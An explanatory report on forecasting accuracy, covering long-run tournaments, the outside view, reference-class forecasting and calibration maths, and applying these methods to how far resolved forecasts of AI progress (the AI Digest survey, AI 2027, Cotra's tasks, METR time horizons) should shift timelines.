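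Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions. The nuclear result depends on three weapons tests, by India and Pakistan in 1998 and by North Korea in 2006. Pakistan tested within weeks of India, so those two are closely related. The statistical test treated 126 combinations of country and period as separate, although each country's 25-year period contains its 5-year and 10-year periods.

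The size of the update depends heavily on how much independent information the results carry. Tetlock and colleagues imagine a bet between sceptics, who expect specialists to have no advantage beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and optimists, who expect an advantage of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The measured advantage was 0.40 for nuclear weapons and about −0.08 for borders. If these two results are treated as exact, they favour the optimists by about 130 to 1. But if the 126 combinations carry only as much information as 25 independent ones, each measured advantage has a standard error of about 0.2, and the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1. Even that ratio is only an illustration, because nobody made this bet before the results were known.

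The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Years ahead | Nuclear specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

The specialists have had the better score so far, since nobody has used a nuclear weapon. But 25 years without a nuclear attack favours the specialists' 11% over the generalists' 18% by a factor of only 1.09. The specialists were also more accurate about which countries would get the bomb, but their estimates for 50 and 100 years were almost the same as everyone else's. As in the 2022 tournament, knowing who had been more accurate did not help settle the long-run number. Tetlock and colleagues add that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists' Brier score on that question would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73.

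### Does skill carry over?

The best argument for trusting accurate short-run forecasters on the long run is that much of their skill is general. They start from base rates, keep their probabilities consistent and notice which facts matter, and none of this depends on when a question resolves. Their accuracy persists from one season to the next, and the nuclear specialists kept their advantage for 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues argue that giving top forecasters no extra weight would mean being certain that some sudden break had made their records uninformative. That is a good reason to give them some extra weight, but it doesn't establish how much.

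There is also some evidence that accuracy doesn't fall sharply over slightly longer periods. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) found no strong evidence in a Metaculus tournament on AI that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those under a year ahead. But two years ahead is still far from 2100, and another comparison, *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, found too many confounding factors to draw a confident conclusion.

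The best argument against relying on short-run accuracy is that people do well on short-run questions mostly by expecting little to change, while the long-run disagreements are about whether something will change drastically. The no-change rule beat individual participants on the 38 questions, and it gives human extinction a probability of zero. A record of events that didn't happen also provides little evidence about which of two low probabilities is more accurate. If one forecaster gives 0.1% to each of thirty unlikely events, another gives 1%, and none happens, the record favors the first by a factor of only 1.3, though their probabilities differ tenfold.

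People's long-run numbers may not be very stable either. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the tournament's long-range forecasts "read more like opinion polls" than predictions. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, asking about extinction in odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages made the estimates about a million times lower. Superforecasters and experts are probably less sensitive to wording, but the Institute did not test that. The experts may also have been unrepresentative. About 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Concern about extinction is common in the effective altruism movement, and 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

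The case for transfer is stronger when the long-run question has the same causes as the resolved ones and similar events have happened before, as with countries building nuclear weapons. It is much weaker for extinction, which has no track record. Suppose, optimistically, that short-run and long-run skill have a correlation of 0.4 and that scores on the 38 questions have a reliability of 0.3. Someone who scored one standard deviation above average on those questions should then be about 0.22 standard deviations above average on the long-run ones, or at the 59th percentile. That might justify giving their forecasts a little extra weight, but the advantage is far too small to settle a disagreement between 1% and 6%.

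A better test is due in 2030, when the tournament's next set of questions resolves. The Institute can then compare people's accuracy two or three years ahead with their accuracy eight years ahead, instead of with their opinions about 2100. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, and a no would favour the superforecasters by 1.09 to 1.

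## When should missed forecasts move a researcher toward the outside view?

In the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules. Missed forecasts may be a reason for a researcher to rely on such rules and think less about the details of each case, depending on how the forecasts missed and what forecasts the rules would have given instead.

The idea of the outside view goes back to a textbook project in the 1970s, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school course on judgement for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how much longer the draft would take, and the answers ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert, who had just forecast about two years himself, said that about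 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. By Kahneman's account in *Beware the 'inside view'*, the team carried on as if nothing had happened and finished eight years later.

The team's first forecast was an inside view, based on the particulars of the case, while the expert's second answer was an outside view, based on how similar cases turned out. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that people tend to treat each problem as unique, and that the inside view makes their forecasts too optimistic by anchoring them on plans and scenarios.

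### Late theses and confident students

People often expect their own project to go to plan even though they know most similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students finishing their honours theses when they would submit. The 33 who finished before the records closed had predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. Only 30% of the students met their best estimate, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible.

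In two further studies, students also stated how certain they were of finishing on time.

| Task | Average certainty | Share who finished on time |
|---|---|---|
| School projects planned for the coming week | 74% | 37% |
| Other projects, such as cleaning an apartment | 70% | 43% |
| School projects planned for the next two weeks | 84% | 44% |

The students in the last row thought aloud while they made their forecasts. About 74% of their thoughts were about the project's future, and only 7% were about past experience. When they explained why an earlier project of their own had been late, they gave causes that were more temporary and specific than those they gave for a friend's late project.

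The thesis forecasts were still informative, because predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.77. Replacing every student's estimate with the group average of 55.5 days would have lost that information. Multiplying each estimate by 1.6 would have corrected the average and preserved the correlation.

### Reference-class forecasting

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg helped turn the outside view into a procedure for public works. In *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), he has the forecaster choose a class of similar past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. This pulls the best guess toward the class average and widens the interval to match the class. In Flyvbjerg's data, construction cost 44.7% more than forecast on average for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, and cost forecasts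 had not improved in 70 years.

The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) gives distributions for cost and time, measured from final approval.

| Type of project | Median cost overrun | Cost overrun that one in five exceeded | Median delay | Delay that one in five exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 19% | 60% | 20% | 61% |
| Roads | 16% | 47% | 11% | 57% |
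| Bridges and tunnels | 20% | 62% | 4% | 40% |
| IT | 0% | 50% | 0% | 58% |

A planner who estimates £100 million for a railway, before any allowance for risk, would therefore need a budget of £119 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £160 million for an 80% chance.

Britain made the method mandatory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park 2021) compares 39 later British transport projects with an earlier Treasury study of 50 public projects, and finds that the average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5%. British planners aimed for budgets that would be enough half the time, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. American planners, who used computer simulations instead, aimed for 70%, and 53% of their 68 projects stayed within budget. The American shortfall is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck, but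 the British surplus is only about one and a half, so it could more plausibly be luck.

A generous budget is easier to keep than a tight one, so these results don't show that planners got better at telling which projects would run over. The British overruns still had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The Treasury study also included projects outside transport, and Park left out cancelled projects, which include many of the worst ones.

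*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found generally favourable results for the method, with important exceptions. In a study of Turkish public buildings, it was most accurate early on, but statistical models did better once detailed designs existed. In Iceland, where road estimates were already fairly accurate, a study found no clear reason to adopt it. Among 57 hydropower projects, it would have stopped some good projects as well as some bad ones. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* (2019) followed a Danish project worth 23.6 billion kroner that missed its objectives despite a reference-class forecast. Some critics also doubt that optimism is the main cause of overruns, and blame complexity and honest error instead.

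### Four meanings of "outside view"

This evidence concerns distributions of past outcomes, but people also use "outside view" for much else. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed things he had heard people call an outside view, including reference classes, trend extrapolation, deference to expert surveys or markets, corrections for bias, and the feeling that an idea sounds too weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. One model of AI timelines appeared on both this list and his list of things people call an inside view. He worried that people trusted the other methods because of the good reputation of reference classes.

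Four of these methods matter most when a researcher reviews their misses: base rates, no-change rules, trend extrapolation, and deference to a crowd or to experts. They can give quite different forecasts. Suppose the best score on a test was 40% two years ago, 50% last year and 60% now. The researcher forecasts 62% for next year, and the result is 71%.

| Method | Basis | Forecast | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
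| Base rate | Comparable tests typically gained 5 points from this level | 65% | 6 points |
| No change | The current score | 60% | 11 points |
| Trend extrapolation | The gain of 10 points a year | 70% | 1 point |
| Deference | The median on a forecasting site | 63% | 8 points |

The researcher missed by 9 points. Trend extrapolation would have done much better, but the no-change rule would have done worse. Someone who responds by resolving to "use the outside view more" could end up at 60% instead of 62%. The methods also fail for different reasons, because a trend depends on which years and quantity the researcher picks, and deferring to a crowd repeats any error the crowd shares, such as the tournament's underestimate of AI progress.

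Kokotajlo recommended dropping the terms "inside view" and "outside view". A critical reviewer of his post replied that the distinction is useful and that people should ask what a speaker means by it. Another commenter thought that outside-view methods all involve looking for patterns, while inside-view methods involve looking for mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder proposal very sensible but stood by his own. Specific names are better for reviewing forecasts, because a researcher can score "extend the last two years' trend" but not "the outside view".

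### Which cases are similar?

Using a base rate requires choosing a reference class, and Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that people often choose the class that suits their conclusion. His *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes a student who planned to finish three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early and finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. If the student now plans to finish 8 days early, the best forecast is about 1 day early. The past results are a good guide because the past cases are as similar to the new one as they are to each other.

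Forecasts about self-improving AI have no obvious set of similar past cases. One blogger classed them with beliefs in a coming new world, which he said had always failed. The economist Robin Hanson extrapolated from the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design. Each class gives a different answer, and he called the argument over them "reference class tennis". He preferred to reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

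Hanson replied in the comments that his case had never rested on one extrapolation and that he was not trying to end the discussion. He saw inside and outside views as a continuum, with outside views relying on surface features widely known to be useful and inside views relying on more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. He suggested comparing how well each side's concepts had worked before. In an earlier email exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Hanson had proposed a reference class even for unprecedented events, made up of past predictions of events that the predictor called unlike anything before. Researchers could count how often such events happened. A reply in that thread objected that if the class isn't immediately obvious, one can't make one up and call it an outside view.

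Hanson's proposal would at least produce a number that people could check, but he only suggested collecting the data and did not report a result. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger where plausible classes give very different base rates. If three classes give an event 5%, 30% and 60%, and there is no good reason to prefer one, the base rate is too uncertain to justify moving an inside forecast far. The objection is weak for railways, since 20 to 30 similar projects are enough under the British guidance.

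A researcher reviewing a missed forecast can easily find a reference class that would have given the right answer. They should therefore choose the class before the outcome is known, or at least without looking at which classes would have done well.

### Five intervals and three misses

Before comparing methods, a researcher can check whether their own intervals are too narrow. Suppose they gave an 80% interval for each of five quantities, and three of the results fell outside. If the intervals really cover 80% of results, the probability of exactly three misses is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.1%. If they really cover 50%, it is 10 × 0.5⁵ = 31.3%. Three misses are therefore 6.1 times as probable if the researcher is overconfident to that degree.

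Suppose a researcher's 80% intervals are either well calibrated or overconfident, containing the true value only 50% of the time. Each miss multiplies the odds of overconfidence by 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and each hit multiplies them by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. If the true coverage is 50%, each interval provides 0.32 bits of evidence on average. A question on which one forecaster correctly says 70% and a rival says 60% provides only 0.03 bits about which of them is right. A few results can therefore reveal serious overconfidence well before there are enough to tell which of two similar forecasters is more skilled.

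Good coverage doesn't prove skill either. Five hits out of five would favour 80% coverage over 50% by more than 10 to 1, but anyone can get five hits by making the intervals very wide.

A researcher can use other people's records to set the starting odds. Tetlock's experts were right only about half the time when they were 80% confident, and the students in the planning studies did no better. A researcher might therefore start at 2 to 1 in favour of overconfidence, and three misses in five forecasts would raise this to 12 to 1, or about 92%. Starting from even odds, the same misses would make the probability of overconfidence 86%, and the researcher should then expect the next 80% interval to contain the outcome about 54% of the time.

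The factor of 6.1 applies only if the misses are unrelated. Intervals that always succeed or fail together provide as much evidence as one interval, so the factor is smaller when misses share a cause.

| Relation between the three misses | Bayes factor for 50% coverage over 80% |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 6.1 |
| Two always miss together | 2.4 |
| All three always miss together | 0.98 |

If one event caused all three misses, the evidence of overconfidence disappears, because the researcher effectively had one miss and two hits, which is about as probable with good intervals as with poor ones. Even a weaker relation between misses reduces the evidence. In the beta-binomial model, a standard way to allow for related yes-or-no results, a correlation of 0.1 between misses reduces the factor to 3.5, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it to 2.2.

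### Widen the interval or shift the median?

The direction of the misses shows what kind of correction to make. An accurate 80% interval has a 10% chance of a miss on each side. If the interval is too narrow and covers only 50%, that chance is 25%. If the median is wrong by half the interval's width, the true median is at one edge, so half of the results fall beyond that edge and almost none beyond the other. The table assumes bell curves and, for the shifted median, that nobody knew in advance which way the forecasts would lean.

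| Result | Accurate intervals | Intervals too narrow | Median shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three above, two inside | 0.6% | 3.9% | 15.3% |
| Two above, one below, two inside | 1.9% | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| Three above with one shared cause, two inside | 6.4% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

Misses on both sides strongly favour wider intervals. If 80% intervals really cover half of the results, the researcher should make them about 1.9 times as wide. Misses on one side favour a shifted median over narrow intervals by about 4 to 1. Nearly all of the thesis students' large errors, for example, were in the same direction. But a single shared cause also tends to produce misses on one side, and in that case the five results hardly distinguish the three explanations.

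A researcher can respond to missed forecasts by widening the intervals or shifting the medians while keeping the same model. The misses support switching to an outside method only if that method's own forecasts, stated in advance, would have scored better on the same questions.

Suppose the researcher's five results fell +0.5, −0.3, +1.8, −2.0 and +2.2 standard deviations from the median of each forecast. An outside rule has the same medians but a standard deviation three times as large. The table compares the outside rule with the researcher's own forecasts widened by a factor of 1.9, a correction that could have been chosen beforehand from other people's records.

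| Forecasts | Results inside the 80% intervals | Probability of the results, relative to the original forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Outside rule | 5 of 5 | 1.03 |
| Original, widened by 1.9 | 5 of 5 | 3.6 |

The outside rule's intervals covered every result, but they were so wide that the rule did no better overall than the overconfident forecasts. The corrected inside forecasts did better than both.

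### Weighting the model and the rule

When the researcher has probabilities from both methods, they can weight the methods in the same way as Christiano and Yudkowsky, by multiplying the starting odds by the Bayes factor. They can then use those weights to average the methods' next forecasts. The starting odds should reflect how well the two kinds of method have worked for other people. The studies that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed favour reference classes for large projects, but with enough exceptions that 2 to 1 seems a sensible start. That number is a judgement, so it's worth trying others.

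The outside rule forecast Kahneman's textbook better than the inside view did. His team wrote down no probabilities, so suppose that its inside view gave 90% to finishing within three years, 5% to taking three to seven, and 5% to taking seven to ten. The outside rule, based on the expert's memory of other teams, suggests 60% for seven to ten years and 40% for never finishing. With starting odds of 2 to 1 for the rule, the combined forecast is a 30% chance of finishing within three years, 42% for seven to ten, and 27% for never, which would already have been a warning. The book took eight years, an outcome 12 times as probable under the rule as under the inside view, so the odds rise to 24 to 1 for the rule.

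Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast in this case "surely a fluke" and says it should not count as evidence for the method. He is right to be careful, since the story is famous partly because the outside view won, and a team that beat its base rate would make a less memorable lesson. But the factor of 12 doesn't depend on that accuracy, because any completion time from seven to ten years would have given the same factor. It gives that team good reason to distrust its next schedule, but it is weak evidence about other teams' schedules.

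The outside rule did worse than the students' own forecasts in another study by Buehler and colleagues. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. The students said they usually finished such work about 1.3 days before the deadline. The table compares their forecasts with the outside rule, which applies this past record.

| Deadline | Students' average forecast | Rule: 1.3 days before the deadline | Actual average |
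|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.9 days | 5.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 14 days | 7.9 days | 12.7 days | 9.1 days |

The students were too optimistic again, by 0.4 and 1.2 days, but the rule was too pessimistic by 1.4 and 3.6 days. If we give both methods bell curves that match the size of the students' typical errors, each result favours the student's own forecast by about 1.6 to 1 on average. Starting from odds of 2 to 1 for the rule, the students' forecasts would typically be ahead after two results and lead by about 5 to 1 after five. Favouring the rule is sensible for large building projects but was wrong for a one-hour assignment, and a few results were enough to correct it.

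The assignment also shows a limit of choosing between two methods by their scores. As results accumulate, the weights move toward whichever method is better, even if a mixture of the two forecasts would beat both. Here the students' forecasts were too early and the rule's were too late. A mixture with 78% weight on the students' forecast and 22% on the rule's matches the average time students took with the one-week deadline. The same weights give 9.0 days for the two-week deadline, and the students took 9.1.

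This blend corrects the average bias but may not improve individual forecasts much. When Buehler and colleagues made some students connect their past record to the new assignment, the average bias nearly disappeared, but the typical error stayed at about 1.9 days. Still, a researcher with an inside model and an outside rule should add a blend as a third candidate, fix its proportions in advance, and score all three on the same questions. Similarly, according to UK government guidance, forecasts for transport projects should be most accurate when they combine estimates built up from a project's details with data on past projects.

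## How far should the forecasts resolved so far move views on AI progress?

Enough numerical forecasts about AI have now resolved to try these methods on the unsettled question of when AI will be able to do the work of its own developers. Three sets of forecasts that people cite in this debate have unusually clear records: the AI Digest's survey about 2025, the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026.

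### The survey about 2025

Most of the 421 survey respondents found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About three quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were probably among the people most bullish about near-term AI progress.

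Epoch AI compared the forecasters' median forecasts with the results. Forecasters could also give an 80% interval for each quantity, and a little over a third did.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (a strong human solution scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
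| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The forecasters' intervals were good. About 78% contained the result across all seven questions, and about 81% did on the five AI tests. The OSWorld figure probably predates the correction of that result. A researcher who assumed that these forecasters were as overconfident as Tetlock's experts would widen their intervals too much. But the 906 intervals were for only seven outcomes, so they are much weaker evidence about calibration than intervals for 906 separate questions would be.

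Cybench was the one test that forecasters clearly got wrong. Some didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny, so their mistake was about how companies behave rather than what AI can do.

The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost exact, but partly by accident. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The earlier forecasters had not seen o3's score and the later ones overreacted slightly to it, so their errors offset each other in the overall median.

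The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the latest annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve), but that used an August number for OpenAI, and the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times. The same growth from the correct starting point would have given about $21.8 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Measured as ratios, the outdated starting figure accounts for about half of the miss, and unexpectedly fast growth accounts for the rest.

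Forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but three ratings by the same company may provide little more evidence than one.

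### Did people who expect human-level AI sooner forecast better?

Epoch AI also grouped the forecasters by when they expected high-level machine intelligence. On the five AI tests, those who expected it by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those who expected it later had a mean of 0.059. Higher scores are better, and scores on the survey's leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

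That test doesn't allow for luck that everyone shared. The group expecting an early arrival tended to forecast higher test scores, so one much stronger model in December 2025 would have helped that group on several tests at once.

More years of results might not separate the groups either. Epoch AI points out that some people expect a late arrival because they expect slow progress on tests, while others expect fast progress on tests but don't think the tests are strong evidence about human-level AI. It describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued that human-level AI is several decades away.

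Suppose people who expect an early arrival give a 60% chance that AI will pass some mark on a test. Half of those who expect a late arrival also give 60%, and the other half give 40% because they expect slow progress. The late group's average is 50%, so a pass favours an early arrival by a factor of only 1.2, and it would take 13 unrelated passes to reach a factor of 10. Passes would provide no evidence against the view of someone like Erdil, who might also give 60%.

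### How fast is progress compared with *AI 2027*?

The AI Futures Project, the research group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates all coding by early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In early 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by dividing the actual pace of progress by the predicted pace, so 50% means progress took twice as long as predicted.

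AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group first averaged the predictions within categories such as compute and revenue, then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Treating each of the 15 predictions separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Those figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The group preferred the category figures because it thinks AI's abilities are more uncertain than the supply of computing power, and because it can track those abilities directly.

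That is a reasonable argument, but the choice of average matters a great deal. The scenario puts the start of the takeoff, when AI first automates coding, about 21 months after publication, and superintelligence about 32 months after. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would start after about 32 months instead of 21. The table does the same calculation for each average, assuming the pace stays constant.

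| Method | Pace | Start of takeoff | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest category average | 58% | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| Mean of the 15 predictions | 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| Median of the 15 predictions | 84% | May 2027 | June 2028 |

The same 2025 results can therefore put the start of the takeoff almost a year earlier or later, depending on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved its own projection to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

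One of the graded predictions concerned the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. On coding tasks, this horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace on the graph the forecasters published with the scenario. But that graph contained an error. Compared with a central trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model, the horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace.

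The 0.66 figure is the right one for judging the group's record, because readers saw the published graph and could have acted on it. The 1.04 figure is a weaker test of the underlying model than it appears, because the group took a trajectory from among those that would reach superhuman coding in March 2027. The group says that forecasts from its newer model would have come out between the two.

Coding scores were further behind. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. The speed-up that AI gives to research software was also behind, mainly because the group has since lowered its estimate of what that speed-up was in early 2025. The original error was therefore largely in the estimated starting point. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted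 $18 billion.

In August 2026 AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and found a pace of 70% to 90%. The new figure partly reflects what happened in 2026, but the group had also changed the list of predictions. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 computing predictions, which had been mostly on schedule. Removing old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it makes the rise from 65% an unreliable measure of how much AI sped up.

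The scenario's largest error in the August grading was about public opinion, where a poll showed no increase in the share of people who consider AI an important issue. The scenario also wrongly predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

### Cotra's ten tasks

In January 2026, Cotra chose two tasks of each of five kinds. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her grades as of 13 August.

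| Kind of task | 80% forecast | August grade | 20% forecast | August grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Very close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not yet |
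| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Clearly not |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. An early review can find successes but hardly any failures, so her count of completed tasks should be compared with the number her forecasts implied by August. By then, 60% of the time between her forecasts and the deadline had passed. If each unfinished task had the same chance of being completed on any given day, an 80% forecast for the year implied a 62% chance by 13 August, and a 20% forecast implied about 13%. On that assumption, she should have expected AI to complete about 3.1 of the easier tasks and 0.6 of the harder ones, or 3.7 in all.

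Only two tasks were clearly done, but the total rises to four with the story game and the mathematics paper, and to five with the birthday party. If the tasks became steadily more likely as models improved during the year, the expected total falls to about 2.6. The results therefore range from slightly behind her forecasts to well ahead of them, depending mostly on how she grades the three doubtful cases. Mathematics was the exception, as several AI systems got perfect scores at the July Olympiad and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions. The mathematics paper was ambiguous because several people doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to write them up.

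In January Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She defined this as meaning that firing the leading company's whole technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. In August she wrote that she shouldn't "mechanically increase" her probabilities for such extreme milestones just because the easier ones had come early. She explained in a footnote that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She added that several people whose views she respected had told her in January that she was probably somewhat too bullish.

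The point about specification is sound. If AI masters well-specified tasks early whether or not it is close to automating research, those early successes are almost equally probable either way, and the Bayes factor is near 1. The advice she had received should have affected her starting probability. Suppose her colleagues' scepticism should have lowered it from 10% to 6%. A Bayes factor of 1.7 from the year's results would then bring it back to about 10%, so she would have updated correctly on both pieces of evidence and ended with the number she began with.

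### 24 hours, 100 hours and 27 hours

Cotra also forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by 31 December 2026. The longest in January was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. According to Planned Obsolescence, her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance to less than 15 hours and a 20% chance to a horizon too long for METR to measure well, probably over about 40 hours.

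Seven weeks later, Cotra judged her January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By then METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But that estimate alone did not contradict her forecast. A horizon that grows from 4.8 hours in November 2025 to 24 hours at the end of 2026 doubles every 5.6 months and would be about 6.6 hours in February, which is inside the interval.

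She had better evidence than the estimate. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that METR's collection had 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the new model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also built web browsers and compilers that would take a person weeks or months. She guessed that by December the horizon on the kind of software tasks METR uses would be over 100 hours "if we could measure this".

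In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The estimated doubling time was about 3.6 months.

| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| January | 24 hours | The longest horizon METR would report by the end of 2026, on whatever tasks it was using |
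| March | Over 100 hours | What models could do at the end of 2026 on METR's earlier kind of task, if anyone could measure it |
| November | Up to 27 hours | What public models did on METR's new tasks |

The January and November figures are comparable, because Cotra was forecasting whatever METR would report and noted at the time that METR would have to make new tasks. If her three percentiles describe a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 27 hours falls at about the 58th percentile. Six more weeks of growth at METR's rate would bring the horizon to about 35 hours by the end of the year, or the 73rd percentile. Her forecast has held up fairly well so far, although she called it much too conservative in March.

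The November figure can't show that her March guess was wrong, because the tasks are different. If the horizon had been 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been about 68 hours in November. Working backwards from the November figure of 27 hours at the same rate gives 4.8 hours in February, just below METR's interval for Opus 4.6. Either the February estimate was too high, or an hour of human work on the new tasks is harder for AI than an hour on the old ones, or both.

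When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though the models hadn't changed (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size could turn a 27-hour horizon into 12 or 62 hours. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so forecasts about the doubling time are better tests of someone's view than forecasts of a particular horizon.

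Doublings of AI time horizons aren't all equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted across the easier range may make the later pace of progress look more certain than it is.

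### Why the AI Futures Project kept changing its dates

The AI Futures Project publishes its expected dates for AI milestones and its reasons for changing them, so its revisions show how much one group of forecasters learned from results. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

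In December 2025 the group's forecast for this moved three to five years later than in its April model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to the new model's assumption that AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding. Hardly any of the change came from resolved forecasts.

By spring 2026 the forecast dates had moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the faster trend in METR's time horizons, and METR had changed its tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. The group also cited its grading of *AI 2027* and the forecasts of researchers at AI companies.

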